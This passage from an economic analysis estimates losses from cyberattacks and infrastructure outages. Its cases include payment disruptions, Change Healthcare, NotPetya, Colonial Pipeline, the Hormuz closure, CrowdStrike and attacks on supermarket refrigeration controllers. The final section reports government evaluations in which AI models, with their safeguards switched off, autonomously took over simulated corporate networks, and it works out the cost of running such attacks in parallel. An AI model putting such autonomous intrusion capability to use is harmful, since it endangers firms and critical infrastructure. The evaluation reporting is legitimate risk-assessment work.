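Other banks received less money than expected and had to find it elsewhere. Small banks became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which makes short-term loans to banks against collateral. Some larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest banks with ample reserves drew those reserves down. These other banks sent fewer payments during normal hours on the first day, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once Kotidis and Schreft counted evening payments, so the disruption seems to have largely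 stopped at these banks. In the journal version of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) conclude that backup plans at the banks and the provider cut the initial effect by more than half.

The study confirms that missing payments spread from bank to bank and that simple backups work, but it doesn't show that they would contain the failure of a top-five bank, which on average sends roughly 10% of Fedwire's value. That is about 14 times as much as all the provider's customers combined.

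### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between US insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Before the insurer UnitedHealth bought it in 2022, its revenue was just over $3 billion a year, or about 0.01% of GDP. It processes 15 billion transactions a year (American Hospital Association, 2024) and one in three US health care claims (Becker's Hospital Review, *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*).

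On February 21, 2024, a criminal gang locked Change Healthcare's systems and demanded a ransom. Hospitals and doctors could still treat patients, but many could not bill for treatment or check patients' insurance coverage. The American Hospital Association surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between March 9 and 12. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reported that 94% of them had suffered financially, more than half of those seriously or significantly, and that over 80% had cash-flow problems. The survey also found that 74% had seen direct effects on patient care.

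Small practices had less money to fall back on. The American Medical Association's *Advocacy Update spotlight on Change Healthcare cyberattack survey results* (2024) reports that 44% of the doctors surveyed could not buy supplies and 31% could not pay their staff. Yet only 15% had cut their office hours, so most of the sector kept working without being paid on time.

Emergency money from UnitedHealth and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, helped. UnitedHealth had paid out $6.5 billion in advances and loans by about the end of April, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Almost all US hospitals took financial hit from Change hack, AHA says*. Medicare advanced another $3.3 billion. Each eligible provider that applied received an amount equal to a third of its claims from August to October 2023, or about 30 days' worth, according to HFMA, an association of health care finance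 managers. The combined $9.8 billion was less than one day of US health spending.

A University of Minnesota study, described by HealthLeaders, found that many hospitals received too much Medicare money, while hundreds with significant losses received none. In late July, five months after the attack, providers still had trouble getting electronic payment records from a few insurers, according to HFMA's *Cyberattack on Change Healthcare brings turmoil to healthcare operations nationwide* (2024).

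Nobody has measured the total loss of output, but a rough calculation gives its scale. US doctors' offices and clinics provide about $80 billion of care a month. If 15% of them cut their work by a tenth for one month, the loss would be $1.2 billion. Under the sales rule, the loss from a month without Change would be about $0.3 billion. The cut of a tenth is a guess, and doctors hurt badly by the attack were probably more likely to answer the survey. Still, the calculation suggests a loss several times what the sales rule implies, but far below the value of the care that depended on Change for payment. If doctors had worked only when insurers could pay them, the loss would have been tens of billions of dollars.

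### What keeps trade going when payments stop

The buffers for payments last for very different lengths of time:

| Buffer | Roughly how long it lasts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hours at the settlement system | Hours | The start of the next business day |
| Cash | About three days of essentials | The notes people already hold |
| Delayed settlement | One day with little harm, a few days with more | Recipients' reserves and savings |
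| Credit from sellers, staff and suppliers | Weeks, sometimes months | Savings and trust |
| Central bank lending | As long as banks have collateral | It does not restore the ability to send payments |

Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland advise people to keep around €70 to €100 in cash each, which should cover essentials for about 72 hours. Cash machines may not work in an outage because they usually need a working link to the bank. Cash can't be used for online shopping and is of little use for payroll. In February 2026 a ransomware attack on the US payment processor BridgePay forced some shops and local governments to accept only cash, as Tronco (2026) reports in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*.

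Digital payments have few offline substitutes. Federal Reserve staff wrote in 2024 that they had found no fully offline system in use. Some services can record a purchase without a connection, but they must connect later to complete the payment, and someone bears the loss if the buyer's account lacks the funds.

Delays of a day or less have been common and mostly harmless. T2, the euro area's equivalent of Fedwire, failed for much of the working day on February 27, 2025, which held up some wages and welfare benefits. It failed twice more within a week in the summer of 2026, reportedly because of a software update (PYMNTS, 2026, *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*). In September 2026, construction work disrupted the Slovak central bank's system for domestic payments. The bank said some money would arrive late but none would go missing (ta3, 2026, *Technická porucha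 v NBS spomalila domáce platby*). Instant payments were unaffected (Teraz.sk, 2026, *NBS rieši technickú poruchu, niektoré platby môžu prísť s oneskorením*). A month later, a Google Cloud outage disrupted several British banks (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*).

Credit can last much longer if people trust one another. In 1970 a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, and people kept trading with checks that no bank could clear until the strike ended. This worked partly because shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers. An online retailer doesn't know its customers this way, and it needs computers to take orders. The unpaid wages at American medical practices suggest that many small firms today would be in trouble within weeks.

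Central bank lending can replace money that a bank expected to receive. It is less useful to a bank whose own systems are down, which may have plenty of money but no way to send it. The loans needed could also be very large. Using 2018 data, Eisenbach and colleagues calculated a $1 trillion shortfall on the fifth day of an outage, equal to about 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. Small banks can borrow quickly only if they have already arranged access and pledged collateral.

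Even so, Tronco describes a survey of 25 central banks in which more than 70% rated a one-day outage at their country's biggest payment company a "critical" or "significant" danger to the financial system. In the same survey, 92% said that offline payments were unavailable or limited. One of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells banknotes and payment technology, so it has an interest in the second result. Concern about a one-day outage is still reasonable, because the outages of 2025 and 2026 left other ways to pay. A failure that stopped cards, transfers and cash machines together would use up the buffers much faster, especially if people feared for their deposits and rushed to withdraw them.

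The sales rule may therefore be roughly right, or underestimate the loss by a modest factor, for an outage that lasts a day or two and leaves people some other ways to pay. If an outage lasted several weeks and left no alternatives, the loss could approach that of a blackout.

### Lloyd's scenario of a global attack

The largest published estimate concerns a cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupts business around the world. Lloyd’s (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions:

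| Version | Loss over five years | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | about $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The mildest version is the most likely, so it gets 84% of the weight. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion.

Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* estimates the loss by comparing world GDP with and without the attack. In this comparison, the shock comes in the first year and economies recover fully by the third. The loss includes disruption at companies that cannot make or collect payments, lower productivity and weaker consumer confidence. Each country's share depends on its online commerce and its financial sector, and the United States loses the most, at $1.1 trillion.

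The world produced about $290 billion of output a day in 2023, so the $2.2 trillion loss in the mildest version equals more than a week of world output, and the average loss equals 12 days. A payments outage that cut output by 10%, which would be severe given the buffers above, would have to last about two and a half months to cost $2.2 trillion. Losses this large require either a very long outage or a deep slump afterwards, as in Lloyd's scenario of a US blackout. The outages of 2025 and 2026 and the attack on Change don't support either assumption. Lloyd's itself calls the payments scenario extreme, because most payment companies run their own software and have few systems in common.

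The stated probabilities are also confusing, because Lloyd's gives 3.32% as the chance of the mildest version occurring within five years but also calls that version a 1-in-30-year event. An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has about a 15% chance of occurring within five years. If 3.32% is the yearly figure, the expected loss is $140 billion a year, not over five years. The labels on the other two versions, 1 in 200 years and 1 in 1,000 years, also fit yearly probabilities better.

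The probabilities are judgments about an event that has never happened. The British government also considered a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. Both assessments came before AI models could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, an ability Anthropic reported for its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, rated systemic cyber risk "severe" and issued a formal warning about such models. Differences between companies' software protect the payment system mainly because attackers must break into each company separately, and AI could greatly reduce the effort that takes.

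## Logistics and fuel supply

Almost all goods have to be moved several times before anyone can use them. A car plant cannot make up for a late truck with extra workers or steel, so transport is a complement to nearly everything the plant buys. Freight also costs little compared with the production that depends on it. If a truckload of parts costs $1,000 to deliver and keeps $200,000 of production going, the delivery is worth only $1,000 under the sales rule. Dew-Becker ranks trucking second, behind electricity, in the damage from very large losses.

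Unlike electricity, though, most goods can sit in a warehouse. If a buyer uses them at a steady rate, the time before a shortage starts is

days of cover = days of stock held / share of deliveries lost

A shop with 10 days of stock lasts 10 days if all deliveries stop and 20 days if half of them do. After that, it can sell only what still arrives. Stocks last about a day for fresh milk or for parts that a factory orders to arrive just before use, several days for gasoline, and months for crude oil.

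Rerouting also helps. If a detour adds ten days to a voyage, arrivals pause once for ten days and then resume at the old rate, provided there are enough ships. A buyer with more than ten days of stock may be barely affected.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that copied itself between computers and made their data unreadable. They had hidden it in an update to tax software that firms in Ukraine had to use, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) puts the worldwide damage at about $10 billion (roughly an hour of world output), the largest publicly documented loss from a cyberattack across several sectors.

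The Danish carrier Maersk, which then had about a sixth of the world's container shipping capacity, was one of the worst-hit companies. It lost its computer systems worldwide. At its terminals in New York and New Jersey, the phones and gates stopped working, and staff switched to paper. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It could do so only because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the malware arrived, which kept the data there intact.

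Maersk's volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand. This took about 3% of the world's container capacity out of use, and other shipping lines could largely make up for it. The attack cost Maersk about $300 million. It also cost FedEx $400 million at TNT Express, its European parcel business, where customers still faced delays six weeks later.

### How the losses reached customers

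*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) measured how the NotPetya attack affected its victims' customers and suppliers. The researchers identified eight listed companies that the attack had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx, the drugmaker Merck and the food company Mondelez. Together these companies reported costs of $1.8 billion. The researchers then used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight.

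They compared each customer's profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of firms in the same country, industry and size group that had no link to a victim. For example, an American maker of medical equipment that shipped with Maersk suffered because Maersk had an office in Ukraine. A similar manufacturer that used another shipping line did not. Nothing about the two manufacturers explains the difference in their luck, so a gap that opens between them in 2017 probably comes from the attack. The results, as a fall in yearly operating profit relative to similar firms, were:

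| Group | Fall in profit, as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| All customers of the victims | 1.3% |
| Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry | 2.9% |
| Customers with five or more | none |
| Customers of victims that spend heavily on research | 1.7% |
| Customers of other victims | 0.4%, within the margin of error |
| Suppliers of the victims | 0.5%, within the margin of error |
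| Customers of the customers | none |

For customers of the firms hit by NotPetya, having alternative suppliers made the biggest difference to losses. Similarly, after storms, customers lost more if the missing product was hard to replace. NotPetya's losses stopped at direct customers, whereas Japan's 2011 earthquake also hurt the customers of customers. The direct customers in the NotPetya case seem to have accepted lower profits and kept supplying their own buyers.

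Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the victims' own losses. This figure is much less certain than the pattern in the table. It equals 1.3% of the customers' combined operating profit, which is about $560 billion a year according to the paper's summary statistics. However, the measured effect is a fall in profit equal to 1.3% of assets, which is a quarter of the median firm's profit. Applied to the customers' $9.1 trillion of assets, this would mean a loss of about $118 billion, which is hard to believe for an interruption of a few weeks. The method also gives small and large firms equal weight, so it is unreliable for estimating total dollar losses. The fourfold ratio is therefore a rough and probably cautious guess. It is also not a GDP multiplier, because it compares profits with costs.

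The study also does not isolate transport, because most of the eight victims were manufacturers or service companies. Gofman (2020), in a discussion of *Pirates without Borders*, lists computer links between firms as another way for such an attack to spread. If the malware also infected some customers directly, part of their loss did not come from missing deliveries.

Bank credit kept the losses from growing. Records from 37 large US banks show that affected customers drew 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more of their existing credit lines than similar firms did. Their banks judged them riskier and charged them more, but they were no more likely to miss payments, and they did not cut jobs or investment. The attack came during an economic expansion. The same customers might have had to stop work if it had come during a credit crunch or alongside an attack on banks.

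The victims also lost business permanently. Within six months, affected customers had found 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to stop buying from the victim.

### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

The Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York. The Miami Herald reported that it moves more than 100 million gallons a day, which the company says is about 45% of the fuel the East Coast uses. On May 7, 2021, the company shut down the whole pipeline to contain a ransomware attack on its computers. It paid the hackers $4.4 million, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, and reopened the pipeline after six days.

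Fuel already in storage should have covered most of that time. An analyst at the price-tracking company GasBuddy expected trouble only if the shutdown lasted more than five days (WITF, *An extended pipeline shutdown could impact gas prices in Southeast U.S.*, 2021). But by Sunday drivers were already filling their tanks (Reuters, 2021). Within days, 12% of gas stations in North Carolina and 8.6% in Virginia had no gasoline (McGraw Hill, *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast*, 2021), and the shortages later got worse.

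Nobody seems to have measured how much of this came from panic buying, but simple arithmetic suggests it was a large part. An average American car burns a little over a gallon of gasoline a day and has a tank of about 15 gallons. If every car had a half-empty tank and its driver filled it, stations would sell nearly six days' worth of gasoline on top of their normal sales. That could empty the pumps even with the pipeline running. The fuel would be in cars instead of under gas stations, and drivers who came late would find none.

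Gasoline prices reached a seven-year high in May 2021, but the Colonial Pipeline shutdown added only about 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas. According to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021), the economists Tsvetanov and Slaria estimated this by comparing daily prices in cities that the pipeline serves with prices elsewhere. Almost all of the increase came once the pipeline was about to reopen, and it then persisted. The delay probably occurred because terminals first sold the fuel they had in stock and then competed to refill.

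Four cents a gallon on all 100 million gallons comes to $4 million a day, most of which moves from drivers to fuel sellers and is not lost output. Colonial's own revenue is also small. *Cyber security of OT networks* gives a loss of more than $25 million a day, which is probably too high because it implies a fee of 25 cents a gallon. Even at that rate, six days of lost revenue would be $150 million, or less than 0.001% of annual GDP. No estimate of the total loss of output exists for comparison. The shutdown ended about when stocks were due to run low, so it shows little about what a three-week closure would do.

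A leak in 2016 disrupted the same pipeline for more than ten days, even though, as Fortune (2016) reported, the company kept its diesel line running and restarted parts of the gasoline line at reduced rates. Gasoline prices in Georgia rose by over 30 cents a gallon. This is a raw price change, while the 4 cents for 2021 excludes nationwide price changes, so comparing the two figures overstates the difference between the events.

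Chicago Booth's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* describes a model that links gasoline price surges to each region's transport routes. The researchers applied it to shutdowns of the Colonial Pipeline. New York can also receive gasoline by sea, but Tennessee and much of the inland Southeast have few sources besides the pipeline.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The largest test of rerouting began on February 28, 2026, with the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of world consumption, passed through the Strait of Hormuz. From March to May, the flow averaged 2.7 million barrels a day, according to the International Energy Agency's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026).

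Saudi Arabia sent more oil through its pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu and raised the port's exports from 2 million barrels a day to over 5 million. The United Arab Emirates used a pipeline to Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and from April also sent tankers along the Omani coast with their tracking signals off.

After these detours, about 1.1 billion barrels still failed to reach the market by the end of May, according to the IMF's *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low*, a blog post from the International Monetary Fund. That is about 12 million barrels a day. The IMF's figures allow a rough account of what filled the gap:

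| What made up for the missing oil | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Stocks that companies and governments ran down | 4 |
| Extra production outside the Gulf | 2 |
| Surplus that was going into storage before the war | 2 |
| Lower use (the remainder) | 4 |

The IEA's separate estimate of the drop in oil use, nearly 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, is similar. So a closure that blocked a fifth of the world's oil cut global oil use by only 4% or 5%. Some of that drop came from switching to other energy sources, for example when Asian power companies burned more coal.

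The Tony Blair Institute's *Beyond Hormuz* (2026) estimates that, without the interim agreement in mid-June, the reserves and workarounds delaying a shortage would have run out in three to four weeks. The world would then have been short of nearly 7 million barrels of oil a day that no pipeline or reserve could replace.

Natural gas, unlike oil, had no coordinated reserve and no pipeline around the strait, and long-term contracts did not help when Qatar stopped deliveries. Pakistan's imports of liquefied gas fell from 12 cargoes in January to two in March. Bangladesh closed four of its five state-run urea fertilizer plants for at least two weeks in the middle of the rice season. Fertilizer prices rose by 80% to 100% worldwide, because gas is the main raw material for nitrogen fertilizer. The closure therefore caused a manageable price rise in rich countries that import oil, but shut down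 whole industries in poor countries that import gas.

The Strait of Hormuz closed again in mid-July. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported a dozen visible commodity vessels over a weekend in September, and by early December visible crossings were at 6% of their prewar level (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026). But counting visible ships would greatly overstate the loss, because many tankers now cross with their signals off. Oil supply exceeded demand in the autumn for the first time since the war began, though diesel was still short (Xinhua, *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4*, 2026).

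### What the Gulf disruption cost

In March 2026, Kilian and colleagues also modeled closures of different lengths, each removing 20% of the world's oil. The last column below adds up the effects on growth that they give for each quarter:

| Length of closure | Highest quarterly oil price | World GDP lost over 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 a barrel | 0.3% |
| Two quarters | $115 | 0.5% |
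| Three quarters | $132 | 0.8% |

The actual shortfall was closer to 10% than 20%, and in the model half the shortfall causes a little over half the loss. Nine months of disruption would then cost about 0.4% of world GDP.

Two other figures are of similar size. The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 was 3.3% before the war and 3.1% in October (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The drop of 0.2 points understates the cost of the war, because heavy investment in AI raised growth over the same period. Vision of Humanity's *The hidden price of the Iran war* estimates a loss of $1.3 trillion, or 0.6% of world output, if a stalemate continues with the strait partly open. The dollar and percentage figures agree only if output is measured at purchasing-power prices, which count goods in poor countries at rich-country prices. At market exchange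 rates, 0.6% is about $0.7 trillion.

A range of 0.2% to 0.6%, or roughly $250 billion to $750 billion, therefore seems reasonable. This range covers the whole energy shock, including damage to oil installations, so blocked shipping accounts for only part of the total.

Before the war, oil sales were about 2% of world GDP, so the sales rule puts the loss from a 10% shortfall over ten months at a little under 0.2% of world GDP. The estimates are one to about three times as large. This is far from the bottleneck case, mainly because of the stocks.

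### When another hub can take the traffic

A port, a strait or a pipeline is a hub, a point that a great deal of traffic passes through. If one hub closes, the loss depends on how much room the others have:

traffic lost = traffic through the closed hubs − spare capacity at the others

When the spare capacity is larger, the loss is zero. Suppose a country has ten equal ports, each running at 85% of its capacity:

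| Ports closed | Traffic that must move | Room at the other ports | Traffic lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 41% |

Closing a second port does damage that closing the first did not, and closing a third adds twice as much damage as closing the second. If the ports normally run at 95% of capacity, closing even one loses 5% of traffic. An attack in late summer or early autumn, when holiday goods fill the container ports, would therefore do more harm than the same attack in February.

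The collapse of a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 resembles the case in the first row. Wreckage blocked the port's main channel, which did not fully reopen until June, and shippers moved most containers and cars through other East Coast ports. Coal was harder to reroute because it needs special loading equipment, so spare capacity at other ports helps only if it suits the cargo.

Longer routes also use up shipping capacity. A round trip that grows from 80 days to 100 needs 25% more ships to carry the same cargo each week. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, most ships waited, because sailing around Africa would have taken longer. From late 2023, attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement made most container lines sail around Africa for many months. Goods kept arriving, but at higher freight rates.

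In the Gulf, the pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz can carry close to 8 million barrels a day, compared with the 20 million that normally pass through the strait, and they were already partly full before the war. Backup routes also have to be ready for use. Iraq's pipeline to the Mediterranean had stood largely idle for more than two years, and it carried only about 250,000 barrels a day when it restarted, a fraction of its capacity. Traffic also does not return immediately when a hub reopens. Only about 10% of ships returned to the strait in June, because owners feared mines and new fighting.

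A cyberattack on logistics can prevent rerouting in a way that a bridge collapse cannot. A company that runs terminals in many ports may lose all of them at once, as Maersk did, and containers already inside are stuck until staff can identify them. An attack on a carrier's booking system can be as widespread. Rivals can take new orders, but they cannot deliver cargo already on the carrier's ships. If competing terminals buy their software from the same supplier, an attack on that supplier could close several ports at once, moving the country several rows down the table in a day.

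## Attacks on one firm and attacks on many at once

An outage has a depth (the fraction of supply lost), a length (the time until supply returns) and a breadth (the number of producers hit at once). Breadth matters because customers can switch only to producers that are still working. If a fire closes one of a town's ten bakeries, the other nine can bake more to make up most of the loss, but if all ten lose their ovens on the same day, the town has no bread.

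### Why one firm usually matters less than its sales

Baqaee and Farhi's correction to the sales rule raises the estimated loss from an attack on a sector whose output buyers cannot replace, but lowers it for an attack on most single firms, because their customers can switch to rivals.

An example shows both effects. Suppose ten equal firms make the same product, with combined sales of 4% of GDP, and each can produce 10% more than usual if rivals fail. The elasticity between this product and everything else is 0.2, as in the electricity example. The sales rule, in the form of simple multiplication, assigns each firm a weight of 0.4%:

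| Firms that fail completely | Sector output lost | GDP loss, sales rule | GDP loss, full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 45% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 78% | 3.2% | 51% |

The sales rule overstates the cost of the first failure tenfold and understates the cost of eight failures by a factor of 16. An attacker who stops eight firms instead of one does more than a thousand times as much damage. Rivals' spare capacity limits the damage from the first failure. Without it, that failure would cost 0.52% of GDP, slightly more than the sales rule predicts.

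### Firms that rivals cannot replace

Some firms have no rival that can take over if they fail. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) looked for such firms in Hungarian tax records, which show who buys from whom across about 90,000 companies. They calculated the share of national production that would stop if each firm failed, by removing one firm at a time and tracing the damage to its customers, which lacked inputs, and to its suppliers, which lost orders. They treated a supplier with a small share of its market as easy to replace.

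The share was tiny for most firms, but about 23% each for 32 of them (0.035%). A firm's size did not explain its rank. These 32 firms scored almost the same because they form a tightly connected core, in which the failure of any one stops the others.

The 23% figure is probably too high for an actual failure, because the calculation assumes that firms have no time to find new suppliers and that manufacturers cannot do without many of their inputs. Missing data can also inflate such figures. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* simulates the failure of single firms in six countries, including a US network of about 6.5 million firms and 340 million links. It finds that a network containing only major links overstates the damage from the worst failures by a factor of ten or more. Like Diem and colleagues, it finds that a few failures cause very large losses and most do not, and that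 a firm's number of links and its sector are poor predictors of the loss. Because the links are estimates from public statistics, the results are more reliable for the number of firms whose failure would cause large losses than for the identity of those firms.

Having several suppliers does not always help either. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) models firms that need several custom-made inputs, each available from a few possible suppliers. A firm can produce only if, for each input, at least one supplier can deliver, and those suppliers face the same condition. Each supply relationship also has some chance of failing on its own, for example through a strike or a lost shipment.

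Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Let x be the chance that a given relationship works and r the fraction of firms able to produce. A particular supplier then delivers with probability x·r, and both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − x·r)². The firm needs both inputs, so

r = (1 − (1 − x·r)²)²

If supply chains are very long, the largest solution gives the fraction of firms that can produce:

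| Chance that each relationship works | Firms able to produce |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 96.6% |
| 85% | 86.3% |
| 84% | 0% |

Production holds up well until the chance falls just below 84.4%, then collapses. With only ten stages of production, the fall is less abrupt: 83% of firms can produce when the chance is 84%, and 42% can when it is 80%.

Separate accidents do little harm in this model because firms have backup suppliers. But a small problem that weakens every supply relationship at once can be disastrous. Elliott and colleagues give the examples of a slight tightening of credit and a decline in the institutions that enforce contracts. An attack on ordering software that thousands of firms share would have a similar effect.

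They also show that firms can choose to operate at the edge of collapse. Backup suppliers cost money, and a firm that pays for them also protects its customers, but the firm has no reason to take that benefit into account. A planner who did would never leave the network at the edge. The result is theoretical and does not establish how close any real economy is to that point. It applies only to inputs that firms must order specially, since a baker whose flour supplier fails can buy flour elsewhere.

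### Jaguar Land Rover

At the end of August 2025, a cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, to shut down its computer systems. Its factories stood idle for more than five weeks and began to reopen on October 8. According to the Office for National Statistics, British output of motor vehicles fell by 28.6% in September. This took 0.17 percentage points off GDP in a month when GDP fell by 0.1%, so the economy would otherwise have grown slightly. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organization that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost more than 5,000 organizations a total of £1.9 billion, over half of it borne by Jaguar Land Rover.

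The company's revenue of about £29 billion a year equals roughly 1% of British GDP. Under the sales rule, a month without production should reduce that month's GDP by about 1%, several times the measured 0.17%. This comparison overstates the gap, because the revenue includes cars built in Slovakia and the value of imported parts that the idle factories did not use, and the 0.17% leaves out suppliers in other industries, such as metals. The £1.9 billion estimate covers those suppliers and the slow restart, and it equals about two thirds of five weeks' revenue. By either measure, the loss was smaller than the company's lost sales.

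The damage also fell mostly on suppliers. A driver who could not get a new Range Rover could buy another car or wait, but a small firm that made parts only for Range Rovers had no other buyer. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that Jaguar Land Rover could support its suppliers. The inoperability model, which passes losses from buyers to suppliers, fits this case much better than it fits a blackout.

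### CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they failed at almost the same moment, and CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue was then about $3 billion a year, or $8 million a day. The estimated loss is about 650 times what the sales rule gives for a day without CrowdStrike's service. The rule also fails here because the faulty update stopped machines that firms needed for all their other work. Losing an input can stop only the work that depends on it, and most firms could work for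 a day without security software.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the machines could not restart by themselves, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its cost at $500 million, while some of its rivals recovered much sooner. A shared component can therefore make many firms fail together without determining how long each one stays down.

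The $5.4 billion equals about 7% of one day's US output. It is an insurer's estimate rather than a measurement, and it leaves out smaller firms and organizations abroad. It also doesn't account for activity that was only delayed, such as trips by passengers who flew later in the week.

### Refrigerators in European supermarkets

Around October 11, 2026, attackers made refrigerators warm up at about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores in France, spoiling the fresh food inside (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). The French cybersecurity agency traced the attack to refrigeration controllers made by Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). These controllers are cheap, and competing supermarket chains use the same ones.

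French shops reacted quickly. Infosecurity Magazine reported on October 15 that the number of Danfoss controllers in France reachable from the internet had dropped by 71%. Three weeks after the first attack, supermarkets in at least nine other countries, from Portugal to Finland, reported the same problem (Coker, 2026, *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*). Some units heated to 50°C. A security researcher quoted by Zorz said that the flaw was the same and that many of the controllers were too old for the manufacturer to fix. A Belgian refrigeration company said a full repair required physical changes to the units as well as new software.

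The attack reached several countries but hit only a small part of each one's food supply. Ireland's SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores, and Sweden's ICA said only a small number of its shops were affected. Shoppers could go to another supermarket or buy dry goods. No official estimate of the cost exists. As an illustration, if 400 French stores each lost €50,000 of food, the total would be €20 million, or about 0.25% of France's daily output. The loss would be far larger if most of a country's supermarkets and cold warehouses used one vulnerable controller, because no rival could then replace the food.

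Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. Coker reports that no group had claimed responsibility and that the cause and perpetrators of the second wave were unconfirmed. He quotes a security executive who says that AI lets attackers search for weaknesses quickly, but the executive was speaking about attackers in general. US authorities had warned in 2025 about flaws in Danfoss controllers, and researchers had counted more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet, so attackers would not have needed AI to find them.

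### How AI could make attacks broader

Suppose a sector has five firms that use different software, and an attack on each firm succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of stopping all five at once is then p⁵, which is 0.2% when p is 30% and 59% when p is 90%. Tripling the success rate against each firm therefore makes a sector-wide outage 243 times as likely. If all five firms depend on the same flawed component, the chance of stopping them all is p, and an AI that finds the flaw has far less work left to do to stop the whole sector.

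The strongest evidence about p comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It tests whether a model can take over simulated company networks without human help. According to AISI, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simple, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

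On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, has strong security controls and contains no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

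| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Four conditions limit what the test implies for real companies. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work. The network had automated defenses but no security staff who could notice an intrusion and respond. AISI also mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, so they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold, though without passwords. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but fewer openings.

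The test therefore shows that these models can take over a well-built network when nobody is resisting. It doesn't show whether they can avoid detection, keep their access or disrupt a business. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and vets customers who want fewer restrictions.

Even with those limits, the test is relevant to attacks on many firms because the attempts are inexpensive and could run at the same time. At the median price, taking over a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000 in computing. Van der Merwe's study of the US grid identified organizational capacity as the main constraint on large attacks, and cheap parallel work by AI partly substitutes for that capacity. An attacker would still have to choose targets, get past the first line of defense and coordinate the timing. Once the first victim raises the alarm, the others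 may also become harder to attack, so the chance of stopping five firms is probably well below p⁵.

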